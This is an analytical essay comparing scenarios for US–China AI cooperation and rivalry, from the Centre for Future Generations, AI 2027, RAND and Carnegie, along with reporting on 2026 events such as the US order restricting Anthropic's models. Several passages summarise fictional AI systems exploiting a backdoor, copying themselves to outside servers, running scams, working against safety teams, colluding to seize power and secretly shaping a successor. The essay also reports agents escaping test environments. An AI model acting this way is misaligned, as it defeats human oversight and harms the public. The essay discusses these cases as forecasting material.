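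WAICO's stated aims include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. For founding members such as Ethiopia and Pakistan, this is cooperation, and it may bring cheaper technology and a say in the rules. An American official is more likely to see a rival bloc. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN and describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. A Chinese commentary summarised by China Policy presents a choice between China's open and inclusive approach and an American one based on export controls. That account is partisan, as is Washington's description of its own technology as "trusted", but both governments are clearly competing for the same countries.

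### Cooperation within blocs and between them

The United States combines international cooperation with technological rivalry. It works with nine partners on common tests, and in August 2026 it launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with its allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports. It also restricts the chips that China can buy. The standards that the EU and the Five Eyes agree on in Augmented Growth, one of the UK government's scenarios for 2030, follow the same pattern.

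Whether a shared test pushes the blocs further apart depends on how open it is. If the allies made their test a condition of entry to their markets and kept its details secret, Chinese developers could not prepare for it and Beijing would probably call it a trade barrier. If they published the method, Chinese laboratories could use it too. The institutes have published their methods, so for now their work seems more likely to help a later agreement with China than to hinder it.

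The two blocs also cooperate on a few things while competing on the rest. The Straits Times reports that Bessent said the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that he argued in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead. A planner could therefore give each scenario two scores, one for cooperation within blocs and one for cooperation between them. In late 2026, cooperation within the American bloc would score fairly high and cooperation between the blocs would score low.

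Many countries don't fit neatly into either bloc. J. P. Singh, a professor at George Mason University, leads a team that uses computers to compare national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. He reports in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea that the strategies fall into groups with similar priorities. EU countries try to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, while Latin American countries build on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain belongs partly to both groups. The United States and China are separate from these groups, and their strategies are mostly about global dominance and research. Singh concludes that something like global cooperation is already happening without them.

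That may be too hopeful. Two governments can promise trustworthy AI in their strategies and then use tests that don't match. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, adds that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built and tested. If they are both right, the countries that find it easiest to agree have the least influence over the developers of the most dangerous systems.

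### Standards that spread without treaties

Companies can spread a standard across borders on their own. A developer that must run a test to sell in one large market will often run it on every model, because maintaining separate versions costs more. Free software has a similar effect. NAAIMES recommends two testing programs, Inspect from the UK's institute and Moonshot from Singapore, which include many public tests. Testers in Nairobi and Ottawa who both use Inspect can compare their records even if their governments have never discussed doing so. For tests of agents, NAAIMES refers readers to a protocol by METR, a private non-profit.

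Private bodies could also issue certificates. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that an American government agency authorise several competing certifiers. A developer that chose to join and met a certifier's standard would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects competition between certifiers to produce better and cheaper methods, and argues that government regulators would adapt too slowly.

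The scheme is American, but foreign governments could choose to accept its certificates, which would amount to mutual recognition without a treaty. Developers might pick the most lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government that authorises the certifiers would also oversee them. A foreign government that accepted the certificates would have no power over the certifiers. It would have to either trust the American overseers or negotiate a role for itself through something close to a treaty.

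Private cooperation also depends on governments allowing it. In a tense rivalry, either government could forbid its companies to show their models or test results to foreigners. Private standards therefore help most in the middle of the axis, where governments aren't ready to sign an agreement but still let their companies cooperate.

### Weak or one-sided standards

Governments can agree on a poor standard. They find it easiest to agree on whatever is least controversial, and the narrow scope of *Best Practice* fits that pattern. Even within this scope, NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can draw testers towards skills that a computer can easily mark and away from those they care about. A model could then do well on an agreed test that barely measures how dangerous it is. That could be worse than having no test, because customers and ministers might relax.

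A standard can also favour whoever writes it. According to NIST (2026), the American agency that houses the US institute, the network's early consensus reflects much of the institute's work, and the institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The finished guide builds heavily on a NIST draft. Some of this influence is harmless, since keeping practice questions separate from final ones favours no country. Choosing which dangers to test for and where to set the limit is more political. A country with leading developers may want a limit that their models already meet, while a country without any may prefer a stricter one because its companies would not have to pay for it.

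These are good reasons to keep improving common standards, but not to adopt separate ones. A bloc's private standard is at least as likely as a common one to serve whoever wrote it, and outsiders are less likely to notice. Even if a common test is weak, governments can see the same result and argue about the limit.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The problem of weak agreements is worst when every country has a veto. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop international rules for weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any deal was likely to be limited to weak terms that every member could accept, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* observes.

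The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The division was mainly between big arms producers and other states, with the United States and Russia on the same side. A planner who expected countries to side with either the United States or its rivals would not have predicted this.

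A group of government experts now has two years to write rules on autonomous weapons. It will also recommend their legal form, including whether to make them a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference didn't decide whether the rules would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said a binding agreement was still possible.

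The experts will also have to decide what the rules should forbid. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. To enforce a ban on unpredictable weapons, inspectors would need a standard much like the one for the virus test, specifying which errors to count, under what battlefield conditions, and how many are too many. States are unlikely to let foreigners test their newest weapons, so compliance with even a binding rule might be hard to verify.

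Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block an agreement. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and got a strong treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

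## The Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios year by year, each with two endings. In "Diplomacy", the United States and China agree on limits to AI in little more than a year, faster than in the UN talks on weapons, because an AI system has escaped and frightened them both. In "Arms Race", neither trusts the other enough to stop until they are close to nuclear war. The other three scenarios are "Plateau", "Big AI" and "Take-off".

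### How the Centre built the set

The Centre began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, and kept the nine that seemed least dependent on each other. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two of the nine are about relations between states:

- **Escalating rivalry:** have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage through AI?
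- **Safety agreement:** have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accepted binding limits on developing the most powerful models?

Both answers can be yes, so the method allows for a race under strict rules, as Kilian's survey did.

Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating rivalry in a world where AI can't make AI research at least three times faster, because it thought governments in that world would not treat AI as a security priority. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, but it is doubtful, since rivalry can also start from what governments expect AI to do.

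The team grouped what was left into about ten storylines and revised them with 20 outside experts, none of whom worked directly for the AI industry. Their comments particularly changed Arms Race, which led only to war in the draft. The team added a second ending after some experts argued that a long standoff was also plausible. The Centre considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

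### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, Özcan and colleagues assume that AI speeds up its own development, that researchers struggle to keep it aligned with human values, that public anxiety pushes governments to act, and that a widely publicised incident leads states to cooperate. Because they assume this last step, the scenario is not evidence that such an incident would lead to cooperation.

In September 2026 the UK and Canada host a summit on AI security. China has no formal invitation, but many of its leading researchers attend and help set up a working group on verifying future treaties. A year later FrontierAI, a fictional American company, releases Nova, an assistant that can act for people across all their devices.

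The turning point comes in late 2027. A user keeps telling Nova to make quick profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor that another copy of Nova had left in FrontierAI's systems months earlier. It then copies itself to rented servers in several countries and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams, before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down.

The damage is small, but people wonder what the next system might do. In early 2028, governments meeting in Washington agree to pool money for alignment research and found a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI "Gigafactories" to safety research. This response is more believable than the treaty in BCG's AI Abundance scenario because no foreign actor is to blame for Nova.

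In February 2029 another American company, EthosAI, announces that it can't make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, such as with making a biological weapon. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting through at least once. EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use only internally.

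The two presidents agree to less than that, over a hotline set up after the Nova incident. They stop their companies from releasing more capable models and ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations, but development inside the companies continues. They restrict releases because anyone can see whether a company has released a model, while outsiders can't be sure what it is training. The deal makes it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI, but it does much less to prevent a system from escaping its developer, which was the original fear.

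In the ending called "Licensed Utopia", researchers learn to detect when a model is being deceptive, and by mid-2030 they have a reliable way to stop models from scheming. In 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies can get a licence to build models up to an agreed limit if they accept audits and inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the treaty's members share. The International Atomic Energy Agency enforces the rules. World economic growth reaches 7% a year, but a few licensed firms dominate the industry, unemployment rises in places, and a country outside the treaty tries to steal a model. Since the treaty comes after researchers can reliably prevent scheming, this ending provides little evidence about whether states could control AI that nobody knew how to align.

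In "Unstable Pause", the deal hinders safety research. Foreign institutes and universities can study only models that companies have released, and these may be too weak to hide deception in the way the newest ones could. Diplomats discuss putting monitors into AI chips, but a government might remove the monitors, bribe the inspectors or secretly make chips without them. In July 2031 a new American president lets FrontierAI run its best system in classified government data centres for a 12-month trial, and China does the same within days. The deal fails without either government cheating, because each openly makes an exception and their generals treat the trials as a sprint.

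### Arms Race

Özcan and colleagues assume in Arms Race that both governments expect AI to determine which country is stronger, that China is close enough to keep trying to catch up, and that nobody can verify what anyone else is building. They also assume that AI depends on chips from very few places, especially Taiwan, so governments can use the supply as a weapon.

In mid-2026, FrontierAI shows the US National Security Council a model that has independently found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The president decides the country can't leave such systems to companies alone.

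| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Late 2026** | Starts a secret project with its three leading developers | Finds out, merges its AI companies into a state-backed consortium and stops publishing models |
| **Early 2027** | Prepares sealed government data centres | Steals several of FrontierAI's models with an insider's help |
| **After the theft** | Keeps it quiet, plans covert retaliation and stops European firms from supplying China's chip factories | Trains its own systems with the stolen models and catches up by June |
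| **February 2028** | Cuts much of the power to China's main AI site, which costs China a month | Attacks power grids near American data centres |
| **July 2028** | Refuses a pause because nobody could verify it | Proposes a pause in military AI and links it to its plans for Taiwan |

State involvement, secrecy and speed reinforce each other here. The US government wants AI for spying and war, so it tells only about 200 people about its project. China's leaders find out and start their own. Each project pools the knowledge of several companies, which speeds up progress. As American models improve, they become more worth stealing, and the theft gives American officials a reason to screen staff more closely and hide more. By 2028 both governments have pushed safety aside. The United States says, correctly, that it can't verify a pause, partly because both sides have spent two years concealing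 their work.

Secrecy also reduces the chance of a shock like the one that started cooperation in Diplomacy. Nova was a product with millions of users, and a non-profit noticed its scams. If a similar system misbehaved inside a sealed government data centre, the few people who knew would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month after the refusal. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliation takes seconds. China hits several American data centres, and the United States warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike.

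In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan instead and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The two governments back down and pause some of their military AI programmes. The EU and several neutral countries help place outside auditors in data centres and chip factories. The auditors struggle to tell ordinary commercial use from secret training, so governments restrict commercial AI too, and markets fall further. The EU then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, wins permission to build its own advanced AI, and becomes the centre of a third bloc.

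In one ending of Arms Race, outside auditors are working in American and Chinese data centres by early 2029. In Diplomacy, this happens only in the happier ending, with the treaty of 2031. The two governments accept stricter checks in Arms Race, where they are on the edge of nuclear war, than in Diplomacy, where they cooperate after a common scare.

### Speed and concentration as the axes

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* charts its scenarios on two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. Neither axis is about relations between states, and cooperation and rivalry arise within the stories.

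Diplomacy shows what causes cooperation, how it grows after the Nova incident and how it is fading by 2031. A single score like those in the UK government's set would hide these details, which are useful to anyone who wants to know when to act. Diplomacy and Arms Race also make a fairer comparison than BCG's two scenarios because they start with similar technology. The Centre bases both on the same initial growth in computing power for training, 3.25 times a year, and on much the same progress in automating AI research until 2027. But they also differ in whether a frightening accident becomes public, so not all of the later divergence comes from how governments behave.

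But the chart doesn't show which worlds are cooperative. Development counts as concentrated whether a few companies are licensed under a treaty or absorbed into state projects. Readers who treat Diplomacy as the cooperation scenario will also miss cooperation elsewhere. In one ending of Plateau, for example, the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing large models after a wave of cyberattacks. The 2029 deal in Diplomacy falls well short of the Centre's definition of a safety agreement, since it has only two parties and doesn't limit development.

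### The lessons for Europe

According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force political leaders to act, partly because agreements are hard to verify. The Centre advises European governments to hire more technical experts, create ways to change rules quickly, and add specific numbers to their scenarios. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and does not cover defence or most of AI's effects on jobs.

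Even if cooperation has to wait for a crisis, governments need to prepare for it earlier. In Diplomacy, they move fast after the Nova incident partly because the British institute already exists and the Gigafactories are nearly ready. In both stories, Europe has influence when it can offer something the two rivals need, such as computing power for safety research or auditors whom both will tolerate, and little when it only objects. In Arms Race, the president of the European Commission publicly condemns the American project, but European leaders soften their criticism after Washington threatens to withdraw its AI products.

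Europe would have trouble building that influence soon. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report by RAND Europe and the Centre, found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies were 6–12 months behind the frontier. They want the Commission's president to order a study of how Europe can benefit from AGI while remaining sovereign, how it can prepare its institutions, and how it can support international stability. They leave the hard choices, such as how much to spend and which dependencies to accept, to that study.

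### A vote inside the American project

Three months before the Centre published its scenarios, a small American team released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a single detailed story with one branching point. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and the company's safety team finds signs that it is working against them. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

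The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would change the outcome. The committee worries about China, but no foreign government takes part in the decision.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause after the vote to continue, but the American president turns them down because his side is winning. The two countries make a deal in 2029 and, under international monitoring, replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one that is supposed to serve everybody. The old systems, both misaligned, have secretly designed it to serve themselves, and humanity permanently loses control.

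After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. The US government takes computing power from OpenBrain's American competitors and tightens its controls on chip exports. It discusses an agreement with China in December 2027 but doesn't reach one until July 2028, when AI systems do most of the negotiating.

Safety in the slowdown ending therefore begins with a decision in one country, whose government becomes more nationalist for a while. An axis from cooperation to nationalism would place the two endings close together, because both go from a race to a monitored treaty, but people stay in control only in the slowdown ending. A treaty does not protect governments that rely on advice from AI systems that have turned against them.

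In both the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027*, China waits to steal American models because it expects to get only one chance, then acts in early 2027 with inside help. It also builds a guarded AI zone near a large power plant. These similarities aren't independent evidence that such events are likely, because the two teams influenced each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre's 20 experts, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as a guide to its own.

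### Revised dates and real events

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their forecasts several times. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for AI that can do the work of the best human programmers by a year and a half. In November they explained that when they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In December they corrected a graph of coding ability, and the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, released an improved forecasting model.

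In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, an event set in December 2027, 32 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 ÷ 0.65 = 49 months and happen in May 2029. They calculated that the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the transition moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

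That grade covers only 2025, and progress has sped up since. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the original dates too early, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their own dates forward again in early 2026. The maintainer of the independent *AI 2027 tracker* now updates it more often because events seem to be moving faster. In the story, the leading company's revenue reaches an annual rate of $55 billion in 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion.

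The political predictions have been less accurate. In Arms Race, Chinese companies stop publishing their models in late 2026. China has moved towards closing its best models, but according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the best downloadable model on 3 December was still Chinese and only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Outsiders cannot check whether the United States has started a secret project, but American officials now help decide who may use the most advanced American models, which is a step in that direction.

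Diplomacy was too pessimistic about when the two governments would start talking. They set up their hotline only after the Nova incident in late 2027, while Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. But the scenario may be too optimistic about how governments would respond to an accident. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those incidents haven't led Washington and Beijing to restrict what their companies release, but they are a weak test because, unlike the Nova incident, they didn't involve a popular product that stole from the public. The most dramatic events in both works are set in 2027 or later.

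### Does a vivid story mislead?

A common criticism of stories like these is that detail makes them more convincing but less likely. In an experiment in the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. One group judged the break alone, and another judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the break. The second group gave a higher probability, even though every future with both events also includes the break.

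Licensed Utopia requires at least six things to happen: an AI system escapes without doing great harm, the public finds out, governments respond by cooperating, the United States and China make a deal, researchers solve scheming, and dozens of countries sign a treaty. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who found each step likely might not notice that the ending was unlikely. Each date or sum of money that the scenario specifies lowers its probability further.

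In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even if each one is improbable. He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They wrote in *AI 2027* that it shows one of many possible futures, and offered prizes for the best alternatives.

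This is a good defence of writing such stories. Because the predictions were detailed, people could calculate that 2025 had run at 65% of the predicted pace, which they couldn't have done from a warning that AI might advance quickly. The defence is weaker against the worry about readers, because a disclaimer at the top does little to stop a good story from sticking in the mind. The parts that people can grade are also mostly technical and commercial, and data on computing power can't be used to check whether a committee would vote 6–4 to slow down.

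Giving *AI 2027* two endings helps, but it can suggest that they are about equally likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, published a critique called *Thoughts on AI 2027*. It praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one, and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The Centre's ten endings make it harder to fix on one future, but without probabilities a reader can't tell which endings deserve the most preparation.

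Kokotajlo and colleagues never meant the slowdown ending as advice, but their team has since described a future it would choose. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Larsen told Axios that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one, and the report quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a deal among all the major powers. The treaty in *AI 2027* came after the decisive safety choices, whereas the deal in the new plan gives people time to make them.

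## RAND's and Carnegie's scenarios: sets built on other axes

Like the Centre for Future Generations, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace left cooperation off their axes. In July 2025 RAND published eight scenarios for American policymakers, arranged by how many actors build AGI and who gains from it. In October 2026 Carnegie, an American think tank, published four for middle powers, arranged by the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap ones. These choices suggest that cooperation is not the obvious way to divide up the future of AI.

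### How RAND chose its axes

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They draw on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list what must be true for a plan to work, ask which of these assumptions could fail, and choose signposts that would warn them of a failure. For example, a government that relies on chip controls to keep its lead in AI assumes that its rivals can't make advanced chips themselves. If a rival's factory began making them in large numbers, that would be a signpost that the government needed a new plan.

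Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures with the largest effects instead of the most likely ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They drafted scenarios from existing research and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the set may give too much weight to technical factors, because most interviewees were AI experts.

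The scenarios that Pavel and colleagues showed interviewees were closer to a cooperation axis than the published ones, and differed mainly in whether governance worked. In "The New Renaissance", AGI develops under strict controls and science flourishes, while in "The Corked Bottle" fear of AGI stops its development. In the rest, governance fails and AI dominates people, one country or coalition seizes control, or non-state actors create a chaotic "neo-medieval" world. But interviewees regularly said that centralisation, meaning how few actors develop AGI, would determine who gained from it. The researchers made centralisation their first axis, partly because the United States can influence it by controlling who gets advanced chips.

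The scenarios' other axis is the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. Combining these four results with two levels of centralisation gives the eight scenarios.

RAND had taken a different view of chips in its earlier work. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued that AI lacked the chokepoints that governments had used to control nuclear technology, because computing power was widely available. They described four futures, each with a different leader: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations, or a consortium of governments, companies and universities from many countries. The consortium was the cooperative scenario, and the 2025 set contains nothing like it.

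### The eight scenarios

The last column of the table is a judgement, because RAND doesn't score its scenarios for cooperation.

| Scenario | What happens | Result of AGI | Place between cooperation and nationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads** | Several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and deny chips to their rivals | Strengthens the US | Cooperation among allies, rivalry with China |
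| **Cold War 2** | The United States and China build roughly equal AGI | Strengthens US adversaries | Nationalism pole |
| **The Wild Frontier** | AGI becomes cheap, and states can't control who uses it | Weakens both | No clear place, because states lose power |
| **The Corked Bottle** | An accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI | Development halts | Cooperative half, with cheating |
| **The New '90s** | The United States pulls far ahead and decides who gets access | Strengthens the US | Nationalism pole |
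| **Authoritarian Advantage** | AGI suits authoritarian states, and China gains influence while the United States turns protectionist | Strengthens US adversaries | Nearer nationalism |
| **The AGI Coup** | Companies and armies rush to deploy AGI systems, which collude and take power | Weakens both | Rivalry at first, then no place |
| **Mushroom Cloud Computing** | China fears falling behind for good and turns to military action | Development halts | Nationalism pole |

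The first four scenarios have several developers and the last four have one clear leader.

In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them. The US government decides the technology is too dangerous to spread widely and takes direct control of development, in a close partnership with American companies. Other countries build comparable systems more than a year later and are years behind in putting them to use. Pavel and colleagues suggest this delay could occur because export controls keep computing power from China, strong security prevents theft, or foreign developers can't find another technical route. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing. The economy booms and the armed forces benefit. The United States also aligns its systems and limits the social disruption they cause.

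In this scenario, the United States decides who may use AGI and who shares in the benefits, and its allies have no say. That makes it a nationalist world by the definition used so far, even if it is peaceful. The scenario's name, however, recalls a decade when the United States had no equal, which many of its allies remember as a time of cooperation.

Cold War 2 is closer to the race in the game-theory models. The United States and China invest in AGI for their economies and armed forces, and each tries to keep chips and research from the other. Both build AGI anyway. They compete to lock other countries into their own systems, and autonomous drones, ships and submarines make an accidental clash near Taiwan more likely. Neither will slow down for safety, because each fears giving the other an advantage. To reduce the danger, Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about AGI development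 and unofficial talks between experts.

They count this scenario as a gain for America's adversaries even though it ends in rough parity. They measure power against each country's position before AGI, so rough parity is an improvement for China.

The Corked Bottle begins with a serious malfunction, such as an AI system damaging critical infrastructure. Governments sign a treaty that limits AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China join but evade the rules and keep funding powerful AI, though more slowly than before. Monitoring is patchy, so each country looks for indirect signs that the other is cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs, new infrastructure or changes in economic growth. Their armed forces also want to use AGI but can't yet test it well enough to trust it.

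Most of these signs would come too late for the other side to respond. A jump in economic growth, for example, would mean a rival had already benefited from cheating. New data centres would give more warning. Pavel and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but both governments also fear the technology, which could make it a trust dilemma. In that case, better monitoring might be enough to save the treaty.

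They compare the treaty to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The 1968 treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States and China would accept much more by opening their own data centres to inspectors.

### Where centralisation and cooperation part

A reader could mistake centralisation for another name for cooperation, or for nationalism. It is neither, because states that share research can do so through a formal coalition, which concentrates development, or by publishing openly, which spreads it. Crossing the two axes gives four boxes:

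| | States cooperate | States compete |
|---|---|---|
| **One leading developer** | No RAND scenario | The New '90s, Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| **Several developers** | The Corked Bottle | Cold War 2 |

The empty box could hold a joint project by the United States and China, or an international laboratory that builds AGI for all its members. Pavel and colleagues include a "small coalition" in their definition of centralised development, but none of their scenarios involves a coalition that includes both countries. American readers may conclude that AGI development can only be centralised if one side wins.

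The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing share the top right box and start from much the same position, with a growing American lead and chip controls that hold China back. In The New '90s, China falls behind without going to war. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, it acts as Japan did in 1941, when Japanese leaders chose war over slow decline under American sanctions. Pavel and colleagues note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. An American official couldn't predict which of these futures the chip controls would bring about from how centralised AI is, because the outcome depends on relations between the two governments.

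The two scenarios in which development halts are also far apart on the cooperation axis, since one ends in a treaty and the other probably in war. The label "decentralised" covers very different worlds too. In Cold War 2, two governments have AGI, while in The Wild Frontier almost anyone can have it, including criminals. The main difference is what AGI costs to build. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could transform Cold War 2 but would do little in The Wild Frontier.

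RAND's set is less useful for stress tests because it uses the geopolitical result as an axis, so each world already specifies whether the United States gains. Chip controls succeed in The New '90s and fail in Cold War 2 because Pavel and colleagues decided that they would. An official can still learn what the policy depends on, which for chip controls includes whether AGI stays expensive, whether allies who make chips and chip machinery will help, and whether China would accept second place. This is a sensible use of assumption-based planning, but it differs from testing a policy in a world whose outcome is open.

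### Eighteen days in June

RAND wrote its scenarios for the country that might decide who gets access to AGI. In June 2026, other countries experienced the effects of such decisions.

Anthropic had been sharing its Mythos models with only a few organisations because the models are good at finding software flaws. It had just extended access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, and had also released Fable 5 to the public. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* explains that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but passes risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker one.

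On 12 June, less than two weeks after that extension, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to foreign governments, companies and individuals, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. It also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

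The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. CNA reported that another company claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

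Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government also lifted the limits on OpenAI's model. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, and Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

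The order may have had domestic causes too. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* connects it to a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Brad Carson, president of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned against letting "impulse and political favoritism" influence such decisions. The request to OpenAI suggests that the dispute wasn't the only cause. Officials also seem to have had a real security concern, since MeriTalk reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and cooperate more closely with the government.

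The motive made little difference to foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access like everyone else. States can evidently cooperate on testing a model while one of them keeps the power to withdraw it. In India, Anthropic had only been discussing access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, with a handful of organisations. A month before the order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

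### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy, Tawil and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, begin with the June episode, which they see as a reminder of how far other countries depend on the US government for access to the best AI. They build their scenarios on two technical questions. One is how fast the frontier advances. The other is the "frontier premium", their name for how far cheap substitutes, such as open models, lag behind the leading systems. They place Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the gap large, and the names of the other three fit the remaining boxes like this:

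| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains. Developers keep their methods secret and learn to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The United States stays ahead in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly. As models become more useful for hacking and war, American security agencies push to limit who can have them, and the world divides into countries with access and countries without. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best strategy for some middle powers is to control something that frontier developers need, or to give the United States some other reason not to cut them off.

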